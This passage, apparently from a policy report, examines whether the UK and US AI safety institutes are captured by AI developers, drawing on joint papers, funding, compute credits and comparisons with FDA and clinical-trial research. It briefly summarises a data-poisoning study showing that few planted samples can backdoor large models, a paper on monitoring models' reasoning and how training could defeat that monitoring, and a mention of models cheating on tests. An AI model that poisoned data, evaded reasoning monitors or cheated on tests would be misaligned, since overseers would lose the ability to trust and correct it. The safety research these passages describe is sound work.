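An institute with 12 joint papers, three with each of four developers, would score 4. If nine were with one developer and one with each of the others, it would score 1.7. The conference figures for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic give 2.8 out of a possible 3, so the field as a whole doesn't lean heavily towards one of them. An institute that leaned heavily towards one developer would be worth a closer look, though the other companies might have turned it down.

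Looking only for company co-authors misses most ties to industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from leading journals. Only 8% had a company employee among the authors, but 49% had an author with a tie to a social media company (past funding, collaboration or employment) recent enough to require disclosure under the journal's rules. Fewer than half of those articles disclosed it. Counting company co-authors would have found about one in six of the articles with ties. A reviewer could apply the same method to an institute's papers by checking each author's funders, collaborators and employers over the previous three to five years. At an institute that hires from developers, though, this might flag nearly every paper, so it would not help distinguish a captured institute from an independent one.

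The topics of joint papers are informative only when compared with those of the papers an institute writes alone. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, has declined. The institutes' mandates also favour testing, so a shared focus on it is weak evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would be an institute studying harms to ordinary users in the papers it wrote alone but never in its joint ones.

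Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the social media articles into five topics and found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern suits companies that would prefer to blame users, but the study can't show that industry money caused it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a pattern could arise without any dishonesty if companies fund researchers whose sincere interests already suit them and then leave them alone. A developer could influence an institute in the same way by joining some of its projects and declining others. A list of the joint projects that developers declined would therefore be more useful than the list of papers.

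### A small count from the UK institute's website

The UK AI Security Institute's blog had 33 posts in its organisation category between September 2023 and 19 February 2026, and four in its red-team category, for staff who attack models to find weaknesses, between 2 September and 26 November 2025. A post counts here if its title or summary names a frontier developer, or one of its models, as a partner or as the subject of a test. This excludes two posts that mention developers only as the former employers of new recruits, and one about ElevenLabs, a voice AI company.

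Three of the 33 organisation posts (9%) and three of the four red-team posts (75%) qualify. Someone could therefore make the institute look close to developers, or distant from them, by choosing which category to report. Anthropic appears in four of the six qualifying posts, OpenAI in two and Google DeepMind in one, so the effective number of partners is 2.3.

That is too few posts to establish a preference for Anthropic, and blog posts aren't papers. Red-team staff have to attack some company's model, so nearly anything they write will name a company. A proper count would apply the same rule to every research paper's author list, and the institute could settle the question by publishing that count each year.

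### What medicine shows about favourable conclusions

The measurement most directly relevant to capture is whether conclusions favour a partner. Medicine has the best evidence on this, partly because most clinical trial reports declare who paid for them, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

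| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.34 means that if 60 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could have made favourable results more common, less common or neither.

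Sponsored studies did no worse than others on the usual quality checks, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that the standard tools for assessing bias cannot explain why sponsored studies favour their sponsors. So a joint AI test might meet every condition of a standard such as AEF-1 and still produce results that favour the developer.

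Company authorship may matter as well as company funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with an industry author and 78.8% of those without. Industry sponsored both groups, so the comparison is closer to the case of a joint paper. But companies may put their own scientists on the trials of their most promising drugs, which would produce the same gap.

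The choice of statistical threshold can also introduce bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe research at Meta in which a benefit to users' well-being was counted as real under a lenient statistical test. Meta's staff and outside academics used a stricter test in studies of possible harms to democracy. A drop in votes for Trump among people who had stopped using the platform failed the stricter test but would have passed the lenient one. A reviewer could check whether an institute's staff require more evidence to call a model dangerous than to say its safeguards have improved.

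Much of this applies to AI: partners can bias a study without fraud, ordinary quality checks may miss it, and readers should compare the conclusions with the results. The 1.34 ratio does not apply, because it measures the effect of a manufacturer's money and the institutes have public budgets. The favourable result is also obvious in a drug trial, where it means the drug works. It is less clear when an institute finds a weakness in a safeguard, since the finding embarrasses the developer if the weakness isn't fixed but makes good publicity if it is. Finally, medicine has thousands of independent trials for comparison, while hardly anyone outside the institutes tests unreleased models. Even if the ratio applied exactly, one favourable conclusion would raise a 20% probability of capture only to 25%.

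### The data-poisoning study

In October 2025 the UK institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) released a study of data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data to make it misbehave later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs hardly any more planted material to poison a large model than a small one.

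Four of the 13 authors worked at the UK institute, three at Anthropic and six at the Turing. The first author and both contact addresses are from the UK institute, which suggests that its staff led the work. Each organisation had at least one core contributor and one senior adviser. It is unclear from the paper who first proposed the question.

The choice of models makes this a reassuring case. The team trained 72 models from scratch and also used open-weight models and a publicly accessible OpenAI model. None of the main experiments needed Claude, so Anthropic couldn't have stopped the study by withdrawing access to it. Training 72 models takes a lot of computing power, though, so a reviewer should still ask who supplied it. The conclusion is also unfavorable to Anthropic, since it implies that large models, including Anthropic's own, are easier to poison than people had thought.

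In *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute gave its own reason for publishing, which was to raise awareness and encourage others to defend their models. It directed readers to Anthropic's website and the full paper for more. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic could have blocked publication.

### The position paper on monitoring models' reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and that some training methods could make this impossible. They did not test any models themselves, so nobody had to supply one.

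Of the 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and six at the UK institute. The three developers supplied 22 authors, or 54%, while Anthropic supplied 23% of the poisoning study's authors. A simple count of joint papers would include both. Korbak, of the UK institute, shared first authorship with Balesni of Apollo Research, a private testing group. All three senior authors came from developers.

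Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers create measures of how well overseers can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. This would take developers some effort and perhaps reduce model performance. But the recommendations leave the decisions to developers, and none of the three lets a government body check the results.

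The 22 authors from developers could have kept the paper's demands mild, but Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and researchers from METR and Redwood Research signed the same text. The authors acknowledged that the science is in its infancy, which is a good reason to avoid firm rules, and stated that they wrote as individuals and not necessarily for their employers. An earlier draft with stronger recommendations would be much better evidence of influence than the list of names.

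### The safeguard tests of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tests that the UK institute and the US centre had run on the company's safeguards. The tests were more collaborative than the word "evaluation" suggests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. The institute would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would probe it again.

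OpenAI supplied prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. Its policies also defined what counted as biological misuse. Under Adan and colleagues' PAAI framework, OpenAI therefore held some authority over the test design as well as control of the models. This arrangement is sensible for testing whether a safeguard enforces OpenAI's policy, but it can't reveal whether the policy itself allows something dangerous.

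Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, with daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic gave both bodies several versions of its safeguards and documents on known weaknesses. After one finding, it changed a safeguard's underlying design instead of fixing a single fault.

The companies also told the public what the governments had found. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* appeared the next day, according to the institute's own list, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) appeared on 25 September. Both are short notices that refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The public learned from OpenAI that the UK institute had judged the safeguards to have become substantially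 stronger. A reader can't tell whether the institute had reservations that OpenAI left out.

This is modest evidence of a problem. An independent institute might let a company speak first because the company knows which details would help an attacker, and the UK institute would presumably have objected to a false account of its views. Still, in late 2024 it had announced its tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on its own website. If it keeps leaving the details of joint work to its partners while reporting its other tests itself, that would be a conduct indicator.

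### Can a partner also be a judge?

Joint work has benefits. OpenAI says the US centre found two serious faults in ChatGPT Agent, and that it fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. It also says the UK institute used its special access to find failures that malicious users would have found much harder to discover. A tester that worked separately and published a report three months later might have left users at risk in the meantime. Joint research may also be better. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which papers by universities and companies together were more likely than others to produce novel and important knowledge.

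An evaluator who has spent the summer improving a safeguard is partly judging her own work when she says it has improved. She may be right, and she knows the system better than anyone else outside the company. But she may also find it hard to tell colleagues she speaks to every week that the whole approach is inadequate, which is how cultural capture can happen through relationships.

Both governments describe helping developers as part of their institute's job. The UK institute says its safeguard work is meant to inform governments and help developers improve their security. NIST says the US centre's task is to work with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks. These descriptions give staff a reason to count a satisfied company as a success, though they are not evidence that a developer influenced either institute. Companies benefit from having the institutes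 as both partners and independent testers. Anthropic wrote of an "ongoing partnership" with the two bodies in September 2025, and its *Voluntary commitments* lists them among the "independent organizations" that test its models.

The UK institute has criticised its partners. Its August 2026 findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came almost a year after the joint safeguard tests. These findings are better evidence about its independence than any count of co-authors, though they don't show what the institute would have published without the partnerships.

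An institute could keep most of the benefits by separating the two jobs. One team would help a developer strengthen a safeguard, and people who had no part in that work would test the result and write the public verdict. The institute could also publish how many faults it reported, how many the developer fixed and how many of the fixes it retested. OpenAI's post mentions more than a dozen detailed reports from the UK institute and describes the changes that followed from some of them, but an outsider can't work out how many faults remained.

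The research organisation RAND has a procedure worth copying for joint papers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) had authors with declared conflicts of interest, so RAND gave the full declaration to reviewers who had no financial stake in the organisations concerned. It asked them whether the methods could systematically favour the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. An institute could do this for every paper with a developer co-author and publish the reviewers' answers. Suitable reviewers might be hard to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about 30% of the 82 reviewers named in the social media articles had recent industry ties, and none of the published articles disclosed them.

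## Money, computing power and government deals with developers

The British and American governments fund their AI safety institutes from taxes, so no company can cut an institute's budget after a harsh report. But companies pay for some of the research the UK institute commissions, donate computing, and sign agreements with ministers who want their investment. These are all exposure indicators, and a reviewer can quantify some of them.

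### What the institutes cost

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year. The press has also reported two larger totals, each covering several years.

In the 2025 spending review, ministers set aside £2 billion for their AI plan. The first figure, £240 million, is the institute's share of this, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. Spread evenly over those four years, the institute's share is £60 million a year, slightly less than the institute's own figure. Mint's *AI oversight* says the institute "got" the £240 million in 2025, which could easily make it look like one year's money.

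The second total is £360 million, from the New York Times report in The Indian Express. It is probably a running total that includes spending before April 2026. That earlier spending would be about £120 million, or less than two years at the current rate, which is plausible for a body that started small in 2023. The article gives no breakdown, so this is a guess. Adding the additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) to the £240 million also gives £360 million, but the newspaper printed its figure in May and the Treasury didn't announce the extra money until October.

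The Treasury's announcement doesn't say how many years the new £120 million covers. If it runs to March 2030 like the rest, the institute will have about £90 million a year.

The US centre will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Indian Express. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its 2024 spending agreement. The UK institute's budget is nearly nine times as large, at £66 million (about $88 million). Both budgets are far smaller than the companies'. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, which is equivalent to spending the US centre's annual budget about every seven hours.

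A small budget can create dependence, because a body that can't afford its own computers or specialists has more reason to accept a company's help. The UK institute is better protected because it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, though this doesn't help with unreleased closed models.

### What happens when the industry pays

The institutes rely on taxes, so they avoid the financial ties to industry that the US drug agency, the FDA, has through user fees. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA fees, and in return it aims to decide on most applications by a deadline. Companies owe the fee for an application whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the money doesn't directly reward approval. But the law has to be renewed every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry.

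Daniel Carpenter, who helped write the standard of proof for capture described earlier, studied these deadlines with two colleagues in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008). They found that after the law took effect, FDA approvals bunched together in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

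| Later problem | Odds ratio, just before deadline against other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Suppose 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn. An odds ratio of 5.5 would then mean that about 10 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence interval would be wide, from about 3 to 36 in 100, because safety withdrawals are rare and a few cases can change the estimate a lot.

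The difficulty of some drugs, which could make them both slower to review and more dangerous, doesn't explain the difference very well, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer. FDA staff disputed the study's data and conclusions in a letter to the same journal. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and a different team again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggested that the deadlines cut short the agency's final deliberations.

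Later safety problems also have to be weighed against the benefit of getting useful drugs sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access under the law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn cost 56,000 at the extreme upper estimate. But *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) found that, up to 16 years after approval, 26.7 in every 100 drugs approved after the law had received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 in every 100 approved before it. A comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of the fees from that of everything else that changed, including how closely the agency watched drugs already on sale.

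If the Philipson estimates are right, the arrangement was worth having even if the industry influenced its terms, so any capture would be weak in Moss and Carpenter's sense. The studies also suggest that the conditions attached to money can matter more than who pays. Neither institute has a legal deadline for finishing a test, but a developer's launch date can have the same effect. A researcher could check for this by comparing how many serious faults other people find after release in models an institute had for a week and in models it had for two months. The institutes would first have to publish when they had access to each model.

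Politicians set the budget of a tax-funded institute, and companies can lobby them. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, says it had asked for more money for the institute and calls the October increase a "welcome win". The industry may support more funding because the institute can't fine anyone and its tests may make customers more confident in AI. An independent institute that did useful work would probably win the same support, so the request is very weak evidence of capture. It would be more telling if the industry asked for a cut soon after a damaging report.

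### Company money in the Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute takes company money for one of its grant programmes, the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The programme began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million.

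| Funders besides the institute | Joined | Amount in the February 2026 announcements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | None given |
| Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | None given |
| British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and research funders | Both dates | None given |
| Philanthropic and investment groups, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures | Both dates | None given |

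A useful measure here is the company share:

company share = money from developers ÷ all the programme's money

OpenAI's contribution alone makes the developers' share at least 21%, and it accounts for 47% of the £12 million added in February. The full share depends on the missing figures and on who counts as a developer. Amazon and Microsoft mainly sell computing to AI companies, but they also build models, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. If the other three companies had given £5 million between them, the share would be 39%. The institute could supply the missing figures by publishing how much each funder gave.

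OpenAI's £5.6 million doesn't pay the people who test its models, and it equals only about a month of the institute's budget. Losing it would hurt the institute much less than losing access to OpenAI's next model. But the team that runs the grants would then have to replace a fifth of its fund, so that team has a reason to keep OpenAI happy.

Companies could also use the grants to influence which research gets done. More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and its staff helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. The announcement doesn't name the reviewers or board members.

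OpenAI has said that its contribution doesn't influence which projects are chosen and only increases the number of vetted teams that get money, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* by the news aggregator Particle.news. The average grant is about £450,000, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for roughly 12 more projects. If the institute had already ranked the proposals, the money only moved the cut-off down the list. A dated ranking would show this, even with unsuccessful applicants' names removed.

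The Alignment Project has a separate advisory board, whose seven members are listed in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They include Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, who is listed only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety and security committee. He was already advising the project in July 2025, before OpenAI gave it any money, and the advisory board may have no say over individual grants. Still, a reader relying on the list would not learn of his connection to OpenAI, the project's largest known company donor.

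The programme also has a conflict that doesn't involve a developer. Yoshua Bengio sits on the advisory board too, and one of the grants went to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. The institute doesn't say whether he took part in that decision. A list of who stepped aside from which decisions would address both his case and Kolter's.

LawZero's grant is also mild evidence against company control. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, which includes a component that checks hypotheses and is trained to have as little agency as possible. Developers, by contrast, are competing to sell AI agents that act on their own. Other grants went to economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives, and to researchers at Stanford who want to make training more predictable. Those topics could help developers as well as the public. Someone would have to compare the successful and rejected applications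 to find out whether the programme avoids subjects that companies dislike.

In February the AI Security Institute expected to open a second round in the summer. It later wrote on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. It gave no reason. A shortage of staff, a change of government or a funder's withdrawal could each explain the decision, but only a funder's withdrawal would be relevant to capture.

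### Credits and discounts

The Alignment Project can also give researchers cloud computing and API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models. A researcher given £50,000 in credits from a single developer will probably study that developer's model, whereas the same amount in cash would let them choose which company's model to study. The public might benefit if the research exposes faults, but the credits also let the company decide which models outsiders can afford to examine.

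Credits are hard to value because the company giving them values them at its own list price. The largest British example is a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute. The government has promised the lab £100 million, and HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in model credits. At face value, the full £200 million would be two-thirds of the lab's resources. If running the models cost the companies a quarter of the list price (an invented figure), the credits would cost them £50 million, and their share by cost would be one-third. A government that wants to be open about such gifts should publish the credits' face value, how much the lab uses and what the lab would have paid as an ordinary large customer.

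The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, while the institute tests whether the same companies' models could help someone create one. If the institute found that a new Anthropic model was dangerously good at designing pathogens, ministers would have to decide how to respond while another of their projects relied on Anthropic's credits. The officials above the institute's scientists could feel pressure even if the scientists felt none. The Treasury didn't say in its announcement whether the companies can stop the credits early, or on what grounds.

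It is also unclear who pays when the institute runs its own tests. An ordinary customer would have paid for the thousands of automated prompts in the anthrax test, but a developer might reasonably waive the charge for safety testing. Free use for testing is much less worrying than a gift, because the company receives the results and can fix its model. The institute could publish the list price of what it uses each year, along with the amount it paid.

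In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to agencies across the US federal government for $1. The discounts might have made officials reluctant to criticise either company, although Anthropic's did not secure lasting goodwill. By the following spring, the administration was in a legal battle with the company.

### The ministry's other interests

Until July 2026 the UK institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also had the job of attracting AI companies to Britain. *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) lists growth and prosperity as the department's first outcome. The indicators for that outcome include investment in research-heavy companies and the number of new "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion). Business adoption of AI is an indicator for the second outcome.

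The institute comes under the third outcome, "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that outcome is the percentage of adults who say they have come across potentially harmful content online, which an anthrax test would not affect. A senior official could therefore do well on the department's published indicators by encouraging companies to adopt AI, but not by finding a dangerous fault in it. The report also counts the institute's access agreements with the major developers among the year's achievements, so losing one would embarrass the department as well as the institute's staff.

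That department signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, another with OpenAI in July and a third with Google DeepMind in December.

Ministers announced the first of these agreements, with Anthropic, together with the institute's change of name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents the agreement as a way to help grow the economy. In it, Anthropic promised to keep working closely with the institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though he insisted that its work would not change. Giving up those subjects might suit a developer, but it also suited a government that wanted to emphasise national security, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic asked for it.

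In its memorandum, OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to look for uses of its models in public services. The memorandum, which isn't legally binding, also provides for OpenAI to share technical information with the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's agreement offers British scientists priority access to some of its scientific models and includes plans for an automated laboratory in the UK. It also covers work with the institute, which announced its own research memorandum with the company the same week.

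Governments can have good reasons to negotiate everything at once, since a minister with something to offer a company may get better access for the testers. But this also gives the company more to withhold. In the formula for dependence on access, L now includes a data centre or a laboratory as well as the next model, and the minister who wants the data centre may also decide how strongly to complain about a fault. The public can read the three memoranda but not the agreements that set the terms of testing, so it knows more about what the companies offered the economy than about what they promised the testers.

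Such deals are easy to count once it is clear which ones to include. By the end of 2025, the government had signed three memoranda with frontier developers, or four agreements if the institute's own is included. The credits for the Biosecurity Lab and a partnership there with Google DeepMind came later. A reviewer can learn little about the institute from the count without also looking at what it did around those dates. Its critical findings of August 2026 came more than a year after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, so the deals did not prevent them.

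In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, moved to a new business department, while the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This partly separated the institute from the government's investments in AI. But the Office also contains an AI Taskforce, whose job is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The Alignment Project's research funders also have mixed interests, since one of them, ARIA, held a commercial licence with Anthropic.

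The government could protect the institute by letting its director publish test results without a minister's approval, and by requiring ministers to record any meeting at which a developer brought up both an investment and a test. This would be more realistic than separating the institute from every part of government that wants growth, which would be almost impossible.

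## Findings that are withheld, delayed or softened

Borrowed models and company money are only exposure indicators. Withheld, delayed or softened findings are the most direct evidence of capture, but also the hardest to detect, because an institute's website gives no sign of a report that was never published. Medical researchers have still been able to measure how much goes unreported in their field.

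### Two studies that had the originals

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The agency also receives the plan for each trial in advance, so a company can't hide a failed trial or change what it was meant to measure. Erick Turner and his co-authors used these files as a complete list of trials for *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They searched medical journals for each of 74 trials, which tested 12 antidepressants in 12,564 patients.

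| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Journal agreed with the FDA | Journal article gave a positive impression instead | No publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | None | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded (48 of the 51 published), but according to the FDA's files, 51% had (38 of 74). The drugs' advantage over a placebo was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

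Splitting the trials by result reveals a bias that the overall publication rate of 69% does not show. Journals published 97% of the positive trials but 39% of the others, and most of the papers on those others claimed success. Turner and his co-authors couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or editors had rejected them.

The second study, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), covers findings that were softened as well as withheld. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a letter with its reasons. These letters were secret at the time, so the public usually had only the company's press release. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues divided 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 into separate statements and looked for each statement in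 the matching press release.

The press releases repeated 93 of the letters' 687 statements, or 14%. Eleven letters had no press release, and another 13 had one that matched nothing in the letter. Some omissions are to be expected, since few companies would put every technical complaint in a press release, but the serious ones are harder to excuse. Thirty-two letters called for a new clinical trial, and in 13 of these cases the company didn't say so in a press release. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, which only one press release mentioned.

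Outsiders could not have done this research because, as The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) pointed out, only the FDA had the letters. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues also worked at the FDA, and their access let them study the refuse-to-file letters it sends at an earlier stage, when it refuses to consider an application. Their paper, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), found that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

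Official files can have gaps too. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, outside researchers asked the FDA for its reviews of six antidepressants. The agency's reply left out the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. The researchers found the figures for four of these trials on a drug company's website.

None of this shows that the FDA was captured. Companies (and perhaps editors) withheld and softened findings, while the agency kept a fairly complete record that it mostly could not or did not publish. A reviewer of an AI institute also has to separate the developer's conduct from the institute's. If a developer's system card leaves out an institute's worst finding, the omission becomes evidence about the institute if staff agreed to it, or noticed it and let it stand when they were free to correct it.

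### How much of its work the US centre publishes

The nearest thing to a complete list for the US centre is a single number. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put the evaluations it had completed at more than 40, including some on leading models that companies had not yet released. A reviewer can use this to estimate:

publication ratio = evaluations with public results ÷ evaluations completed

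By about that date the centre had published at least three assessments of its own. The first was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, in September 2025. The centre then assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers a model it tested in April. The American and British institutes had also published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. These five are 12.5% of 40, and the true ratio would be a little lower because the centre had completed more than 40.

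That figure is uncertain. NIST gives the total straight after describing its agreements with developers, so it may not include tests of Chinese models. In that case only the two joint tests would count, and the ratio would be at most 5%. On the other hand, the first DeepSeek report covered several models, so counting models instead of reports would give a higher figure. Leaving out unreleased models, which nobody would expect a public report on, would also raise the ratio. If ten (an invented number) of the 40 evaluations were of unreleased models, the first estimate would rise to 17%.

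Even a publication rate of 5% would be weak evidence of capture. The agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so much of the work was probably never meant for the public. If a reviewer thinks that 60% of captured bodies with this job would publish so little, and that 50% of independent ones would too, a 20% probability of capture would rise to 23%.

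The reviewer would learn much more by splitting the ratio by result, as Turner and his co-authors did. If the centre had published most of its reassuring results on American models and none of its alarming ones, that would be strong evidence of bias. But NIST gave only a total, with no list of models or results, so outsiders can't split the ratio this way.

A public register could fix part of this problem. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. In the meantime, medical journals had begun to insist that researchers register a trial before starting it, and a 2007 law had made registration compulsory for many trials. The share of negative trials that journals reported in line with the FDA's view rose from 11% to 47%. The exaggeration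 of the drugs' benefit fell by half, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only clearly FDA-approved doses.

The new rules probably helped, though Turner and colleagues accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of the change without them, and the newer group had only 15 negative trials. The government had also failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines from those who broke the law, so a register for AI tests would need someone to check it.

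An institute could make a public record of each evaluation when it begins, listing the developer, the subject and the date. For an unreleased model, it could use a code number and add the name after launch. Outsiders would then know which evaluations had never led to a report, even if they couldn't read the results.

Turner and colleagues also recommend Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone has the results. An institute and a developer could similarly agree before a test on what the institute will publish. If the model then did badly and the developer wanted the findings withheld or softened, it would have to ask the institute to break the agreement, and that request would give reviewers a kind of evidence they almost never get.

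### Why the reports are about Chinese models

The centre published two more assessments in July 2026, one of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and one, carried out with the UK institute, of Moonshot's Kimi K3. That brought the total since September 2025 to five, all of Chinese models.

The centre's evaluations of Chinese models aren't all unfavourable. The first found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and the centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. But NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The centre could have left that out if it wanted only to flatter American companies.

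NIST says the centre's mandate includes assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems. This explains why the centre reports on Chinese models, but not why it has stopped issuing separate reports on American ones.

Confidentiality may explain the rest. The centre can test DeepSeek's and Z.ai's open-weight models without an agreement, so it owes those developers no confidentiality. It tests the leading American models under agreements whose terms are mostly secret, and those terms may restrict what it can publish.

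American open-weight models would help show whether confidentiality explains the centre's silence about American products. Google and Meta have both released some, and the centre could test them without the developers' permission. If confidentiality is the reason, the centre should be as willing to publish a critical report on one of these models as on GLM-5.2. If it reported on Chinese open-weight models year after year and never on comparable American ones, a reviewer would have to consider politics or industry influence instead. Politics would still be the more likely of the two, given the administration's wish to beat China.

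The centre also publishes work on methods. NIST lists a publication on the statistics of model evaluation and another on monitoring AI systems after release, and its *CAISI Research Blog* covers both contests in which people attack AI systems and the ways models cheat on tests. This work is useful to other evaluators, but customers can't use it to find out whose model is safer.

The reports on Chinese models do include American models for comparison. According to NIST, the assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking sets its scores beside those of several other models, and includes OpenAI's GPT-5 in a comparison of how closely models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Counting reports by title alone would miss these results. But they mostly show how American models compare with Chinese ones, and reveal little about the faults that the centre found in its other tests.

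### How long findings take to appear

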